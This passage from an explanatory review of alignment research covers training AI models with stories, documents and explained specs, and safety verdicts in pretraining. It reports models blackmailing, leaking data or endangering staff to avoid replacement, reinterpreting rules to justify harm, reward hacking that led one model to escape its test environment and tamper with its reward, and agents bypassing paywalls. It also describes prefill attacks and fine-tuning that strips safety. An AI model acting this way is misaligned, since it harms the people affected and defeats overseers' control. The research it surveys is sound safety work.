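One of the added instructions, which told the model to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals", worked in a similar way. It normally made misbehaviour more common, but when Kutasov and colleagues put it before well-behaved responses during training, misaligned actions fell further. This gave the model practice in behaving well under pressure to misbehave, though the instruction contains no argument for good behaviour.

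The team took a pretrained model with no chat training and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, then on general chat transcripts. Misaligned actions fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This supports the idea that Claude's default expectations of AI characters came from fiction about AI, and that the new stories changed them.

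However, stories can also give reasons. A narrator can describe why a character makes a decision, which is partly why Kutasov and colleagues chose stories. Many of their later stories also showed the AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers do not know whether those themes matter or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would work as well.

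They also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. Training on a large set of these documents, combined with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats with the same information, perhaps because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining.

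Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But they may not have fully adopted its principles, since the trained models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### The same demonstrations with different explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* isolates the effect of explanations better because Li and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave, and midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

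The cheese experiment used two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

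The documents could have taught these values without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues checked this with models that read the documents and received general chat training but no cheese preferences. These models generalised less well. A small calculation shows how the two stages can reinforce each other. Treat training as if it weighed three hypotheses $H$ about what the model should value: affordability, American culture or neither. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after the demonstrations $D$ is:

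$$P(H\mid D)\propto P(D\mid H)\,P(H)$$

Suppose that the documents set the starting probabilities $P(H)$ at 0.30 for affordability, 0.03 for American culture and 0.67 for neither. The model is then trained on demonstrations of ten cheese choices, each with a probability of 0.9 if the model holds either value and 0.5 if it holds neither. The probability of affordability rises to about 0.90 and that of American culture to about 0.09, while that of "neither" falls to about 0.01. The demonstrations therefore make the model act on one of the two values, and the documents determine which. Real training doesn't calculate this explicitly, and a liking for cream cheese alone would also fit the data.

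This is the most direct evidence that demonstrations can leave the intended lesson ambiguous and that an explanation can resolve the ambiguity. The experiment didn't involve safety, so it also shows that the problem isn't specific to judgements of harm.

### From cheese to agents

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of termination can undermine good judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that demonstrated the same attitudes. In the tests, each model worked as a company's email agent, learned that another model might replace it, and had an opportunity to leak data or endanger an employee.

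Training on both the documents and the demonstrations cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on either alone left the rates much higher. Demonstrations that included a chain of thought, modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 percent. That comparison leaves out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning stage, which might have narrowed the gap.

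Training on documents and then on demonstrations without a chain of thought also worked better than training on demonstrations with one. Models can therefore learn to reason well about such situations without direct training on their reasoning. This could be useful in practice, because training on a chain of thought may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

With enough examples, however, the advantage may disappear. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents let Qwen2.5 reach comparable results with about 40 times less demonstration data. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the demonstrations had no chain of thought, and 10 times less when they had one. These ratios don't count the documents as training data. With 80,000 demonstrations that included a chain of thought, Qwen3 took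 almost no misaligned actions, with or without the documents. Explanations might therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed without teaching anything that a large set of reasoned examples couldn't. The scaling results come from a single training run at each setting, and a test on which both methods score near zero can't show which is better.

The spec's focus on self-preservation also matches the failure in the tests, so the results provide little evidence about unrelated kinds of misconduct. One of the team explained in the comments on the forum version that the models in the agent tests had received chat training before they were trained on the documents. Another commenter worried that a model with an established identity might learn to comply with a spec without adopting it. The default method puts the documents before any chat training, which should reduce that risk.

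Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts the method to a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that training on chats instilled the intended traits robustly, including in out-of-distribution situations. The model was trained on documents about the same traits before the chats, so the two stages may depend on each other.

### Explained rules and additional rules

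Explanations make a spec longer, and the extra detail might help more than the reasons do. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead broke each rule into many subrules, making it as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

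Both longer specs made the models behave better than the rules alone did. The clearest difference between them was in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action, which the team calls policy misuse. The table shows the rates in percent.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with more subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

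A rule against endangering the company, for instance, could seem to favour leaking a document that embarrasses a reckless manager. Explaining the rule's purpose makes that reading harder to defend, while a list of subrules helps only if one of them covers the case. This is consistent with experiments by Jin and colleagues, in which long lists of rules in the prompt made some models easier to attack. But subrules did help here, so both explaining rules and adding detail can help specify behaviour.

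### Safety verdicts in pretraining text

If models fall back on what they learned in pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover, developers could also change pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a small classifier's verdict after each one. The verdict was "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for unsafe passages. An end-of-text token followed each unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. Fine-tuning used the same format and added a verdict on the user's request at the start of the response.

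These verdicts are labels, so the method is closer to Li and Kim's classification token than to *Teaching Claude Why*. The experiments also concern harmful answers rather than agents. They are relevant because they test whether a lesson lasts better when the model learns it early.

The team first showed why removing harmful text from pretraining may not be enough. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which a model may explain that drug B leads to heart failure but must not tell a user which drug causes heart failure. They trained small models on text without any forbidden statements. When an attacker supplied the start of the response, the models still gave forbidden answers 30.6 percent of the time, because they could reverse the facts they had learned. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on harmless questions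 fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Inserting verdicts reduced the forbidden answers to 7.6 percent and kept accuracy at 75 percent.

The team pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text with verdicts included, and compared it with a model trained on verdicts only during fine-tuning. The model with early verdicts recognised 91.2 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 percent for the other, but the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct was slightly lower, at 94.9 percent rather than 97.8. When fine-tuned on harmful answers, it also kept checking its own responses for longer. But it had been trained on far more verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show whether timing or quantity made the difference.

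The habit was still easy to remove. The robust results depended on the developer controlling fine-tuning, mixing in a few safety examples, and adding a marker to the prompt that starts the self-check. Without the examples and the marker, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 20.8 percent for models fine-tuned on harmless data, and from 7 to 79.5 percent for those fine-tuned on harmful answers. Putting labels into pretraining therefore doesn't make safety inseparable from the rest of the model. Li, Tang and colleagues also tried adding short logical hints that linked one passage to the next. The hints helped against attacks through the prompt but did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening safety.

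### Cheating during training and the behaviour of current agents

Better principles may not be enough if later training rewards a model for ignoring them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

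Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went as far. Nobody had explained to the model why it should cheat, yet it acquired a general drive for high scores. Rewards alone can therefore teach a broad disposition, which weakens any claim that models generalise widely only when they learn reasons.

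Anthropic found signs of a related problem in real incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. Its preliminary analysis points to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model that reasons towards a goal can misuse principles much as the Qwen models misused their rules. Anthropic has also followed up the blackmail research with case studies of less obvious misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

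In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, such as paywalls, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company judged the real-world impact minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A paywall looks much less like an ethical dilemma than an email about an affair does, so training on dilemmas may carry over to it less well.
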